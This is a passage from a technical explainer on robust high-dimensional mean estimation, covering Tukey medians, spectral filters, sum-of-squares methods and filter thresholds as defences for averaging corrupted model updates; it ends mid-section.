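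This comparison also bounds the error. The Tukey median is at least as deep as the honest mean, so its depth is also at least 45%. If it lies a distance t from the honest mean, the half-space that starts at the Tukey median and faces directly away from the honest mean must contain at least 45% of all the vectors. Corrupted vectors make up at most 10% of the total, so at least 35% must be honest vectors in that half-space, which is 39% of all the honest ones. On a bell curve, 39% of the values lie more than 0.28 standard deviations above the mean, so t is at most 0.28. For small ε the bound is about 2.5ε, which is twice the unavoidable error for any d.

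The calculation assumes that the honest vectors divide as expected in every direction at once, which takes about d/ε² samples. An estimator needs that many to reach error ε even without an attacker, so in this sense robustness requires no extra data.

Finding the Tukey median is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every input, and Diakonikolas and Kane report that the heuristics for approximating it get worse as the dimension grows. They also describe a more direct method, which takes an ordinary median along a number of directions exponential in d, then solves a large linear program to find a point consistent with all of those medians. Replacing the median with a trimmed mean gives the best possible order of error for sub-Gaussian and bounded-variance data as well. But even 2ᵈ directions would be about 10³⁰ at d = 100.

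### The breakthrough of 2016

The two groups that broke this trade-off between accuracy and speed in 2016 worked independently and got slightly different guarantees.

Lai and colleagues reached an error of order ε√(log d) for Gaussian vectors with variance 1 in every direction. They needed about d/ε² samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is nearly as few as with no corruption. For Gaussians with other covariance matrices, the error was of order √(ε‖Σ‖ log d). They also proved similar bounds for any distribution with bounded fourth moments.

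The algorithm of Lai and colleagues discards the most distant vectors, then separates the d/2 directions of largest variance (the upper half) from the rest (the lower half). An attacker can easily make the single direction of largest variance misleading by placing a few vectors far out on both sides of the mean. Keeping the shift out of the whole upper half is much harder, because the attacker would have to add a large excess of variance in d/2 directions, and can't do that once the distant vectors are gone. The plain average is therefore accurate in the lower half. The algorithm keeps that average and repeats the process on the upper half until one dimension is left, where it takes a median. A million dimensions need about 20 rounds. The errors from different rounds are perpendicular, so their squares add up, which produces the √(log d) factor in the total error. Lai and colleagues ran the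 algorithm on 5,000 vectors of 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

Diakonikolas and colleagues, in the original version of *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, removed the dimension from the error. For Gaussian vectors with variance 1 in every direction, they reached an error of ε√(log(1/ε)). They gave two algorithms, a spectral filter and a convex program that looks for weights that make the vectors' weighted covariance resemble that of honest vectors. They also handled a Gaussian whose mean and covariance are both unknown. This needed about d³/ε² samples at first and d²/ε² after they improved the analysis, which is close to the fewest possible for learning the whole distribution.

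With d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the coordinate-wise median has an error of about 10, Lai and colleagues' algorithm about 0.037 and Diakonikolas and colleagues' about 0.021. Diakonikolas and colleagues' algorithm is only slightly more accurate than Lai and colleagues', but it has a larger advantage: its guarantee holds against an adversary who deletes honest vectors, whereas Lai and colleagues' original bound covered only an adversary who adds corrupted ones.

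### The last logarithm

That left a gap between ε√(log(1/ε)) and the Tukey median's ε. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gave strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can close it. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows only as a fixed power of n, d and 1/ε.

The proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual samples. They query the average of some function over the distribution and receive an answer of limited precision. Spectral methods, moment methods and many kinds of local search can all work this way.

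In the hard examples, the data are Gaussian in every direction except one. Along that hidden direction, the mean of the honest data has shifted, and the adversary has altered the data so that the first m moments match those of an unshifted Gaussian. An algorithm therefore can't detect the shift from means, covariances or any other moments up to order m. It has to examine moments of order m + 1, and there are about d^(m+1) of those. Guessing directions at random doesn't work, because in high dimensions nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the hidden one, and the data look Gaussian along any such direction.

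The best error that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can guarantee is therefore ε√(log(1/ε)). A statistical-query algorithm that reaches order ε needs a running time that grows at least as d to a power of order (log(1/ε))^(1/4), and the same paper gives an algorithm whose running time grows as d to a power of order √(log(1/ε)). This limit does not apply in Huber's model, where an efficient algorithm reaches order ε. The extra factor of √(log(1/ε)) matters little in practice, since it is only 1.5 at ε = 0.1 and 2.1 at ε = 0.01.

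### Unknown covariance

The server faces a more serious barrier when it doesn't know the honest vectors' covariance matrix Σ. With far fewer than d² samples, filtering methods then guarantee only the target rate plus √(ε‖Σ‖), even if the honest vectors are Gaussian. With about d²/ε² samples, the 2016 filter for Gaussians also estimates the covariance, which reduces the error to order ε√‖Σ‖, up to logarithmic factors.

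To see where the extra error comes from, suppose that a fraction ε = 1% of the vectors are corrupt and all lie 10 units out along one direction. They shift the mean by 0.1, which is √ε, and add about 1 to the variance in that direction. If we know that the honest variance there is 1, a measured variance of 2 reveals the corruption. Now suppose we know only that no honest variance exceeds 1, and the honest vectors hardly vary in the attacked direction. The measured variance is then about 1, the same as in many other directions. The corrupt vectors would still stand out clearly along the attacked direction, but the variance no longer shows which direction to check.

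Partial knowledge of Σ reduces the extra error. Oliveira and colleagues (2026) analyse algorithms that can take a guess at Σ as an input. Let τ be the most by which the guess overshoots the true variance in any direction, plus the most by which it undershoots. The extra error is then about √(ετ). If the server makes no guess, τ is the difference between the largest and smallest honest variances. With all variances between 0.9 and 1.1 and ε = 0.01, the extra error is at most about 0.045, instead of about 0.1. It is zero if all the variances are equal, even if the server doesn't know their common value. Unlike earlier algorithms, these don't require the number of bounded moments as an input. But the updates to a large model may vary in only a few thousand directions out of a billion. The smallest variance is then zero, so without a guess the extra error is again about √(ε‖Σ‖).

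The server could first try to estimate Σ from the corrupted data. If computation time is ignored, a number of samples proportional to d is enough to estimate the variance in every direction to within 10%. Efficient algorithms seem to need far more. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart showed that statistical-query algorithms with substantially fewer than d² samples need exponential time, even when ε is as small as order 1/log d.

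Fewer samples are needed when ε is smaller. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, reduced the number from about εd² to about ε²d² + d, apart from a small extra power of d, which nearly matches the known lower bounds. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this lowers the number from about a million samples to about 20,000. Once ε is well below 1/√d, robustness requires almost no extra samples. However, an estimate of Σ within 10% in every direction still leaves τ as high as 0.2‖Σ‖, so it would only about halve the extra error.

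### Sum-of-squares methods

Higher moments can reveal the attack when variance doesn't. In the example above, the corrupted vectors raise the average fourth power along the attacked direction to about 100, compared with 3 for a bell curve with variance 1. Checking every direction is easy for variance, because it only requires finding the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. For fourth powers, even approximating the largest value over all directions takes more than polynomial time on some inputs, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory.

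Sum-of-squares methods look for an algebraic proof that covers all directions at once. Suppose that d = 2 and each honest coordinate is independently +1 or −1. Along a direction (a, b), the average fourth power is a⁴ + 6a²b² + b⁴. This is at most 3(a² + b²)², because the difference is 2a⁴ + 2b⁴, which is a sum of squares and so can't be negative. This proves that the average fourth power is at most 3 along every direction of length 1, without checking each direction separately. For a moment of order p, we can find such a proof, if one exists, by solving an optimisation problem whose size is about d raised to a multiple of p.

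The estimator described in *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (Storozhenko, 2026) searches for a dataset that differs from the received one in at most a fraction ε of the vectors and has a sum-of-squares proof that its p-th moments are small. This dataset and the honest one share at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of their vectors. Small moments limit how far the remaining vectors can pull either mean, so the two means are within order ε^(1−1/p) of each other. With fourth moments, the error bound is of order ε^(3/4), or about 0.03 at ε = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for filtering.

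The honest data must have such a proof, and for years researchers could show this only for special families. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues proved in *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (2024) that every sub-Gaussian distribution has one, although many specialists had expected exceptions. Until then, the best error that an efficient method could guarantee for general sub-Gaussian data was √ε. Storozhenko extended the result to all log-concave distributions, some of which have heavier tails, such as the exponential. The error is at most of order pε^(1−1/p)√‖Σ‖, even if the covariance is unknown, but the theorem requires ε to be below about 0.2%, whatever p is.

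The number of samples Storozhenko's algorithm needs is pd/ε raised to a power proportional to p, and its running time is a still higher power of n and d. A better algorithm probably couldn't avoid this. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues cite lower bounds for several broad classes of algorithm as evidence that an error of ε^(1−1/t) on sub-Gaussian data requires a number of samples that grows as d to a power proportional to t. For a model with a billion parameters, even d² samples would require 10¹⁸ participants. The realistic target at that scale is therefore the √(ε‖Σ‖) error that filtering already achieves.

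### Heavy tails and sparse means

If the honest data have only a few bounded moments, the best achievable error is still ε^(1−1/p), but efficient algorithms may not be able to reach it. *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (Hopkins and Li, 2019) gives evidence that they can't improve on √ε by the known method, certifying the moments. Improving on √ε this way would refute the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture that it is hard to tell whether a network contains a small, nearly isolated group of nodes. Statistical-query bounds can't settle whether efficient algorithms can do better, because they count only queries, and a known algorithm gets the optimal error with few queries but then needs exponential time to process the answers.

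*Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2 → q Norm* (Hopkins and Tiegel, 2026) improves on the √ε error for small ε by again allowing some dependence on d. With bounded fourth moments, the error is of order ε^(3/4)d^(1/8), which is better than √ε when ε is below 1/√d. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.0001, it is about 0.003, compared with 0.01 for filtering and a best possible 0.001. With a billion parameters, ε would have to be below about 0.00003, so a server would need more than 30,000 participants for the method to improve on filtering against even one attacker.

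Another way to change the limits is to assume that the mean is sparse, with at most k nonzero coordinates. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, reach an error of nearly ε for sub-Gaussian vectors with variance 1 in every direction, using about k² log d/ε² samples. If the covariance is unknown but ‖Σ‖ is at most 1 and each coordinate has a bounded fourth moment, they reach an error of √ε with about k⁴ log d/ε samples. Coordinate-wise methods have errors √k times larger than the best possible here. For d = 10⁹, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the two sample sizes are roughly 200,000 and 2 million, ignoring constants. Their main algorithm takes time proportional to at least d², down from d⁴ for earlier methods, which is still 10¹⁸ steps for a billion parameters.

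## Running a spectral filter step by step

Spectral filtering relies on the fact that corrupted vectors can't move the mean far without raising the variance in the direction of the move. If a fraction ε of the vectors shifts the mean by Δ, those vectors must lie on average Δ/ε away from the honest mean in that direction, so their average squared distance is at least (Δ/ε)². Since they make up a fraction ε of the data, they add about ε × (Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the variance. With ε = 0.01, a shift of 1 adds about 100.

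The server doesn't know which way the attackers pushed the mean, but it can find the direction in which the vectors vary most. The variance in that direction is the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. If this eigenvalue is no larger than honest vectors would produce, the attackers can't have shifted the mean far in any direction, so the mean is accurate.

The proof takes a few lines. Let g be the distance between the mean of the corrupted vectors and the mean of the honest ones, and let v be the direction from one to the other. The overall mean lies εg from the honest mean, so Δ = εg. The variance of two groups combined is the weighted average of their separate variances plus a term for the gap between them:

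variance along v = (1 − ε)h + εc + ε(1 − ε)g²,

where h and c are the variances of the honest and corrupted vectors along v. The last term equals (1 − ε)Δ²/ε, and c can't be negative. If the top eigenvalue is at most 1 + λ, it follows that

Δ² ≤ ε((1 + λ)/(1 − ε) − h).

Suppose ε = 0.1 and the top eigenvalue is 1.1. If the honest variance is known to be 1 in every direction, then h = 1 and Δ is at most 0.15. If the honest variance is known only to be at most 1 in every direction, h could be 0 and the limit on Δ rises to 0.35. Neither limit depends on d, and the second case gives the √ε rate that applies when the covariance is unknown.

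### Stability

The certificate limits the distance to the average of the surviving honest vectors. Under strong contamination, the adversary can shift that average by deleting honest vectors. Deleting the most extreme ones also lowers h, which leaves more room for corrupted vectors.

Stability limits both effects. Diakonikolas and Kane define it for honest vectors with mean μ and variance 1 in every direction. A set S of such vectors is (ε, ρ)-stable, where ρ is at least ε, if these two conditions hold for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of S:

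|average over S′ of v·(x − μ)| ≤ ρ

|average over S′ of (v·(x − μ))² − 1| ≤ ρ²/ε.

In words, no matter which small fraction of the honest vectors is removed, the rest still have a mean within ρ of μ and a variance within ρ²/ε of 1 in every direction.

For example, dropping the highest tenth of a standard Gaussian moves its mean by 0.195. Dropping the most extreme tenth, half from each end, lowers its average square from 1 to 0.62, a change of 0.38. A large Gaussian sample with ε = 0.1 is therefore stable with ρ of about 0.2, because the mean moves by less than ρ and the average square changes by less than ρ²/ε = 0.4.

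Diakonikolas and Kane show that about d/ε² sub-Gaussian vectors are very likely to be stable with ρ of order ε√(log(1/ε)). If we assume only that no variance exceeds 1, about d/ε vectors give ρ of order √ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both sample sizes are larger than d, so these results don't apply to a training run with few participants.

Once the honest vectors are stable, the rest of the argument uses no probability. If the top eigenvalue is at most 1 + λ, the mean of the corrupted data is within order ρ + √(ελ) of μ, whatever the adversary did. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, every known robust mean estimator of this kind uses stability or a variant of it. Oliveira and colleagues use a version that removes weight instead of whole vectors and compares the variance with Σ instead of 1, so the honest variances don't have to be equal.

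### The algorithm

Each vector xᵢ starts with weight wᵢ = 1. If the top eigenvalue is too large, the filter reduces the weight of the vectors responsible and checks again.

1. Compute the weighted mean m = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ.
2. Find the unit vector v along which the weighted variance around m is largest. This is the top eigenvector of the weighted covariance matrix.
3. If the variance along v is below a threshold, output m and stop.
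4. Otherwise, give each vector that still has weight the score sᵢ = (v·(xᵢ − m))², its squared distance from m along v. Keep the εn highest scores and set the rest to zero.
5. Multiply each weight by 1 − sᵢ/s_max, where s_max is the highest score, and return to step 1.

On each pass, the vector with the highest score loses all its weight, so the filter must stop after at most n passes. Like the trimmed mean, step 4 needs an upper estimate of ε. Step 3 needs a threshold, which is harder to choose.

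This example reuses the honest vectors (5, 3), (1, −1), (4, 0) and (2, 2), with the corrupted vector (100, 100). The mean is (22.4, 20.8), and v points almost exactly along the diagonal. The variance along v is about 3,100, compared with 4 for the honest vectors alone. With ε = 0.2, step 4 keeps only the highest score, which belongs to (100, 100), and step 5 reduces that vector's weight to zero. On the next pass the largest variance is 4, which is below a threshold of 5, so the filter outputs (3, 1), the exact average of the honest vectors. If step 4 had kept every score, the honest vectors would have lost 5 to 8% of their weight and the output would have been (3.01, 1.01).

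### Why the corrupted vectors lose more weight

A filter can't avoid taking some weight from honest vectors, but it only has to take at least as much from the corrupted ones in each pass. The corrupted vectors start with a total weight of εn, so the honest vectors lose at most εn over the whole run, however many passes it takes.

Each vector loses weight in proportion to its score, so the group with the higher total score loses more. If the variance along v is 1 + λ, all the scores add up to n(1 + λ). Stability means that the honest vectors account for about n of this, which leaves about λn for the corrupted ones. If the filter used every score, the corrupted vectors would lose more weight than the honest ones only when the variance had roughly doubled.

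Keeping only the εn highest scores makes the filter more sensitive. At most εn vectors are corrupted, so these scores add up to at least the corrupted vectors' total of about λn. Stability limits how much the honest vectors contribute to that sum, because no small fraction of them can account for much of the variance. With ε = 0.01, the most extreme 1% of a bell curve accounts for only about 8% of its total squared distance from the mean. The corrupted vectors therefore make up more than half of the kept total once λ reaches about 0.17. Diakonikolas and Kane's general proof has looser constants and requires λ to be at least 8ρ²/ε, about 0.6 here.

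The argument fails when λ is small. Most of the highest scores may belong to honest vectors, and a filter that keeps running would then remove more honest vectors than corrupted ones.

### Filtering the all-ones attack

In the all-ones attack with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, the coordinate-wise median was off by 1.4, the trimmed mean by 1.25 and the plain mean by 1.0.

Along the diagonal, the corrupted vectors all project to 10, while the honest ones follow a standard bell curve. The variance there is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9.9. In every perpendicular direction it is 0.9, because the corrupted vectors add no variance. The diagonal is therefore the top eigenvector.

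The overall mean projects to 1, so each corrupted vector has a score of (10 − 1)² = 81. Honest scores average 2. The corrupted vectors make up the entire highest-scoring tenth, and one pass removes them, which eliminates the error. Even if the filter used every score, the honest vectors would lose only 2.5% of their weight and the error would fall from 1.0 to 0.025.

The same attack is easier to detect in higher dimensions. At d = 10⁹, where the median's error was 4,400, the variance along the diagonal would be about 90 million. This again assumes enough vectors to measure the variances accurately, which would take far more than a billion.

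An attacker who knows about the filter would place the corrupted vectors closer to the honest mean. If the threshold is 1.4, placing them all 2.4 away in the same direction raises the variance just to the threshold and shifts the mean by 0.24. The certificate gives the same limit for ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.4, so the attacker can't shift the mean further by adding vectors, whether d is a hundred or a billion.

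### Hard, randomised and soft removal

The algorithm above uses soft removal, which lowers the vectors' weights gradually. A hard filter deletes every vector beyond some cutoff, and a randomised filter deletes each vector with a probability proportional to its score.

The differences appear in the disguised version of the all-ones attack, where each coordinate of a corrupted vector is 0.5 plus independent noise with variance 0.75. Along the diagonal, the corrupted vectors now have mean 5 and variance 0.75. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vectors are corrupted, their scores average about 21 and the highest is about 53, so one soft pass removes only about 40% of their weight. Ignoring sampling error, the filter progresses as follows.

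| Soft passes completed | Variance along the diagonal | Error of the weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.06 |

A hard filter that deletes the 1,000 highest-scoring vectors would remove about 95% of the corrupted ones in a single pass, along with about 50 honest ones. But overestimating ε does more harm with this filter. In the original all-ones attack, a server that deleted a fifth of the vectors instead of a tenth would lose a ninth of the honest ones, nearly all of them from the side away from the attackers, because the filter measures distance from a mean that the attackers have already shifted. The error would be 0.21, but measuring from the median of the projections would reduce it to about 0.06.

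*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) describes an implementation that measures from the median and chooses its cutoff by comparing the projections with a Gaussian. It finds the point nearest the median beyond which there are clearly more vectors than expected under a Gaussian, and deletes every vector past that point. In the disguised attack, about 10% of the vectors lie above 3 on the diagonal, compared with about 0.1% for a standard Gaussian.

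This test requires knowing how the honest tails behave, a stronger condition than stability. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that, for Gaussian data, at most a third of the vectors the test deletes are honest. They report that deterministic deletion seems to fall short of the best possible error when all that is known is a bound on the honest variance. They trace deleting outliers along the top eigenvector to earlier work on classifiers trained with malicious noise. The filter in that work was designed to delete only outliers, and its error grew with the logarithm of d.

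Randomised filters avoid the tail condition. One version deletes each vector independently with probability sᵢ/s_max. Another draws a single random cutoff between 0 and s_max and deletes every vector that scores above it. Each vector has the same chance of deletion in both versions, and the expected losses match those of a soft pass. However, a random cutoff deletes vectors in batches. In the disguised attack, about 40% of possible cutoffs lie below 21, and any of these would delete at least roughly half of the corrupted vectors.

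To analyse the randomised filter, Diakonikolas and Kane count the corrupted vectors that remain plus the honest vectors lost so far, including those the adversary replaced. The count starts at 2εn. It can't be negative, and it can't rise on average because each pass is expected to delete at least as many corrupted vectors as honest ones. The chance that it ever reaches 6εn is therefore at most one third. With 10,000 vectors and 100 corrupted, the count starts at 200 and has at least a two-thirds chance of staying below 600.

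Independent deletion has a much smaller chance of failure, which falls exponentially with εn. Even so, Diakonikolas and Kane see advantages in the random cutoff. On real datasets it usually finishes in a few passes, whereas a soft filter may need as many as εn. Because the count can't rise on average, any risk of unusually bad results comes with a chance of unusually good ones. Soft removal seems the better choice for a server with 20 participants, because it would need few passes anyway and its guarantee doesn't depend on chance.

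### Scoring several directions at once

An attacker can make the filter run longer by splitting the corrupted vectors among several directions. Suppose d = 100 and the corrupted tenth consists of ten equal groups, each 10 away from the honest mean along a different axis. The variance is about 1.9 along each of these axes and 0.9 along the other 90. A filter that checks one direction at a time may need about ten passes.

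In 2019, Dong, Hopkins and Li proposed quantum entropy scoring, which covers many directions. As Anderson and Phillips describe it, the score is (xᵢ − m)ᵀU(xᵢ − m), where U is the matrix exponential exp(αΣ) divided by its trace and Σ here is the covariance of the received vectors. The weight U gives each eigenvector grows exponentially with the variance along it. With α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is proportional to the squared length of xᵢ − m. As α grows, the top eigenvector comes to determine the whole score. Anderson and Phillips use α = 4, which in this example gives the ten attacked directions about 85% of the total weight. A corrupted vector in any group then scores about 8, while honest vectors average 1, so one pass can act on all ten groups.

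### Recursive halving

The top eigenvector doesn't always point along the shift. Lai and colleagues give an example in which a tenth of the corrupted vectors act as decoys. Suppose again that d = 100 and ε = 0.1. The decoys, 1% of all vectors, are split evenly between +10 and −10 on the first axis. The other corrupted vectors, 9% of all vectors, sit at +3 on the second axis. The variance is 1.9 along the first axis and 1.64 along the second, so the top eigenvector points along the first axis, even though the mean has shifted only along the second, by 0.27.

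A filter removes the decoys, which have the highest scores on the first pass. The second axis then has the largest variance. Lai and colleagues' recursive halving algorithm avoids relying on a single direction by using the plain average only in the lower-variance half of the directions in each round.

The variance certificate explains why the average is safe in the low-variance half. After the algorithm has dealt with very distant vectors, each corrupted vector lies within order √d of the mean, so their total extra variance over all directions is at most of order εd. If some direction in the lower half had extra variance λ, each of the d/2 directions in the upper half would have at least that much, and the total would be at least λd/2. So λ is at most of order ε, and the shift in the lower half is at most of order √(ελ), which is ε.

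To reduce the influence of distant vectors in Gaussian data, Lai and colleagues give each vector the weight exp(−‖x − a‖²/s²), where a is the coordinate-wise median and s² is proportional to an estimate of tr Σ. The weight depends only on distance from a, so the median's error of order ε√d has little effect because it is small compared with the typical distance of √d. For data with only bounded fourth moments, their algorithm keeps a fixed fraction of the vectors, those closest to a central point.

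Recursive halving needs half the eigenvectors in each round, while a filter needs one per pass. The error of recursive halving also includes the extra factor √(log d). Its proof assumes new samples for every round, which simplifies the argument, but a server with a fixed set of updates can't provide them. Filtering is therefore usually the better choice, although later work still uses the idea of treating low-variance directions separately. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a later filter for attackers who only add vectors, which uses the plain average in most directions and an exhaustive search in the few with high variance.

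### Gradient descent on the weights

A server can also search directly for weights that make the largest variance small, instead of deleting vectors until the variance is acceptable. It has to cap the weights, because putting all the weight on one vector would give a variance of zero. If no vector may have more than 1/((1 − ε)n) of the total weight, at least (1 − ε)n vectors must have nonzero weight.

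This problem isn't convex, so a search that always moves downhill could in principle settle on a bad solution. Suppose all the honest vectors are at 0, all the corrupted ones are at 1, and the corrupted ones have a total weight of q. The variance is q(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0 and q = 1 and highest at q = 1/2. A downhill search that starts below q = 1/2 moves toward the honest vectors, while one that starts above it moves toward the corrupted ones.

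The difficulty is that the weighted mean moves as the weights change. Variance around a fixed centre would be linear in the weights, and the convex program of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses this linearity. When a set of weights has too much variance along v, the program temporarily fixes the centre to get a linear inequality that the honest weights satisfy and the current ones don't. It uses these inequalities to narrow the search. This method works for any stable data but is slow.

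In *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent*, Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) showed that ordinary gradient descent works even though the problem is not convex. They allow each vector at most 1/((1 − 2ε)n) of the weight and consider approximate stationary points, where no small permitted change in the weights would lower the largest variance much. They prove that, for Gaussian data with variance 1, any such point gives a mean within order ε√(log(1/ε)) of the true one.

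The certificate gives the intuition. Suppose the current weighted mean is off by Δ along v, the variance along v is 1 + λ, and the honest variance is 1. Measured from the shifted mean, the honest vectors have an average score of 1 + Δ², so moving a little weight towards them lowers the variance if λ is greater than Δ². But a shift of Δ adds about Δ²/ε to the variance, much more than Δ² when ε is small. So if moving weight towards the honest vectors no longer lowers the variance, Δ must be close to zero.

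Gradient descent also resembles filtering. The derivative of the variance with respect to wᵢ is (v·xᵢ)² − 2(v·xᵢ)(v·m), which equals the filter's score minus a term that is the same for every vector. Each step therefore subtracts an amount proportional to the score, then adjusts the weights to satisfy the cap and add up to 1. This adjustment can return weight to an honest vector that an earlier step penalised, which a filter never does.

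The number of steps proven to be sufficient is impractically large. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Cheng and colleagues prove a bound of n²d⁴ steps, or nd³/ε with a smoothed version of the largest variance. For n = 10,000, d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these bounds are 10¹⁶ and 10¹¹ steps. Anderson and Phillips run 15 steps by default. *Outlier-Robust Sparse Estimation via Non-Convex Optimization* (2021) gives a shorter proof that covers sub-Gaussian and bounded-covariance data. It also shows that less exact stationary points are good enough, which reduces the number of steps.

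### Mirror descent and the one-third limit

Oliveira and colleagues analysed four such reweighting methods. All four compute one top eigenvector per step and use the same scores, but they change the weights differently. The projected subgradient method subtracts a multiple of the score, as above. Entropic mirror descent multiplies each weight by exp(−γsᵢ), where γ is the step size. The multiplicative weights update multiplies each weight by 1 minus a small multiple of the score, much like a soft filter. The fourth method, mean-induced mirror descent, is new. It limits each step mainly by how far the weighted mean would move, rather than by how much the weights would change.

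Averaged over the run, all four methods reach the same accuracy. After T steps, the error left by stopping early is proportional to T^(−1/4) for the first three and T^(−1/2) for mean-induced mirror descent, so halving it takes 16 times as many steps for the first three but only 4 times as many for mirror descent. But each step of the new method must solve a quadratic optimisation problem over the n weights, and tuning it requires an estimate of the largest honest variance. For every method, the error from stopping early also grows with the length of the longest vector, so it helps to discard extremely long vectors first.

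The guarantees require the trimmed fraction k/n to be below 1/3, where k is slightly larger than the number of corrupted vectors and each weight is capped at 1/(n − k). The example with honest vectors at 0 and corrupted vectors at 1 shows why. If k vectors are corrupted, the cap limits them to k/(n − k) of the total weight, which is below one half exactly when k is below n/3. Every permitted set of weights is then on the honest side of the variance peak, where reducing the variance always reduces the corrupted vectors' weight. Above n/3, some permitted weights are on the other side. Oliveira and colleagues note that Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt had already found that stationary points can be arbitrarily bad from ε = 1/3 upwards. If the server computes the top eigenvector only approximately, the proven limit is slightly lower, at about 0.32 when the variance along the computed direction is 10%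 below the maximum.

Simulations agree with the one-third limit. Oliveira and colleagues drew 500 Gaussian vectors with 5 or 10 coordinates and replaced a fraction ε of them with copies of a single point at distance 3 from the mean. Up to ε = 0.3, all four methods came close to the average of the surviving honest vectors. Between 0.3 and 0.4, all four broke down. At 0.45 and above, they found weights with a smaller top eigenvalue than the honest data had, but the resulting mean was far off. The corrupted vectors could hold more than 80% of the weight, so a small variance no longer meant that the mean was accurate. The simulations used very few dimensions and one simple attack, so they support the one-third limit better than they predict performance on model updates.

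The condition is harder to meet with few participants, because a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ requires k to exceed the number of corrupted vectors by at least log(3/δ). With 20 participants, two of them corrupt, and 95% confidence, k has to be at least 8. This is 40% of the participants, so the theorem doesn't apply even though only 10% are corrupt.

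## Setting the stopping rule and recognising a wrong one

A spectral filter stops when the largest remaining variance falls below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the filter stops early and leaves corrupted vectors in the average. If it is too low, the variance of the honest vectors alone exceeds it, and the filter keeps deleting them after the corrupted ones are gone.

Setting the threshold too low is usually much worse than setting it too high. The variance certificate limits the damage from a high threshold. With ε = 0.1 and an honest variance of 1, an attacker can shift the mean by at most 0.3 under a threshold of 1.7, and by at most 0.75 under a threshold of 6. The damage from a low threshold has no such limit, because the filter may continue until it has almost nothing left to average.

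### Why the standard threshold fails when n is close to d

Anderson and Phillips tested the case where there are about as many coordinates as vectors. They drew Gaussian vectors with 500 coordinates and variance 1 in every direction, corrupted 10% of them, and gave every method the true ε. They then measured each estimate's distance from the true mean, averaged over five runs. In their standard attack, the corrupted vectors form a tight cluster at distance √d from the mean in a random direction, so their lengths look normal.

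| Method (d = 500) | Error, n = 500 | Error, n = 200 | Seconds, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | 0.0002 |
| Filter, standard threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.48 |
| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, standard threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.70 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Recursive halving | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.81 |
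| Gradient descent on the weights | 1.08 | 1.68 | 82 |

With n = 500, the average of the 450 honest vectors would be about √(500/450) = 1.05 from the true mean, so the corrected filter removed nearly all of the attack's effect. With the standard threshold, the same filter produced an error more than five times as large as with no defence.

The standard threshold, from Diakonikolas and colleagues' published code, is 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or 1.69 at ε = 0.1. It assumes that n is so much larger than d that the covariance of the honest data has a top eigenvalue close to 1.

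With few vectors, the top eigenvalue is much larger than the true variance. For example, if the true variance is 1 in every direction, ten honest 1,000-coordinate vectors will each have a squared length of about 1,000 and be nearly perpendicular to one another. Along the direction of any one vector, that vector contributes about 1,000 and the others almost nothing, so the measured variance is about 1,000/10 = 100. For n Gaussian vectors with d coordinates and the same true variance, the top eigenvalue is close to (1 + √(d/n))², which is 121 here.

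When n = d the formula gives an expected eigenvalue of 4, so honest data alone can never get below 1.69. Deleting vectors raises the expected eigenvalue, because d/n rises as n falls. It is 10.5 with 100 of the 500 vectors left and 65 with ten left. The average of m honest vectors has an error of about √(500/m), so an error of 13.49 corresponds to about three remaining vectors and 20.81 to about one.

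Anderson and Phillips replace the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where t allows for chance variation. They set t = 10, which gives 6.0 at n = d = 500 and 10.8 at n = 200. The formula comes from a theorem about random matrices: if every entry of an n by d matrix is an independent standard Gaussian, its largest singular value is at most √n + √d + t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2). Squaring this and dividing by n gives the threshold. The theorem measures variance from the true mean and the filter measures it from the sample mean, so they add a term for the difference, and their simplified proof then requires d/n to be at most 16. That restriction seems unnecessary. Variance along any direction is smallest when measured from the sample's own mean, so the change can only lower the eigenvalue, and the formula holds for any n and d.

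A value of t = 10 is also very cautious. With t = 3, honest data would exceed the threshold at most about 2% of the time, and the threshold at n = d = 500 would be 4.6. But the extra caution adds little error. Even if an attacker did everything a threshold of 6 allows, the total error would be about 1.3, compared with 1.05 for the honest average.

The standard threshold becomes safe once (1 + √(d/n))² is below 1.69, which requires n to be about 11 times d, or 5,500 vectors at d = 500. At that ratio, a billion-parameter model would need about 11 billion participants. In the experiments, the standard filters jumped from terrible to nearly optimal as the amount of data grew.

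The corrected methods also stayed close to the honest average under several other attacks, including two separate clusters and a mixture of obvious and subtle outliers. They did no better than the plain mean when the adversary only deleted the most extreme honest vectors in one direction. This lowers the variance, so no variance threshold will reveal it.

### Estimating the honest variance from the trace

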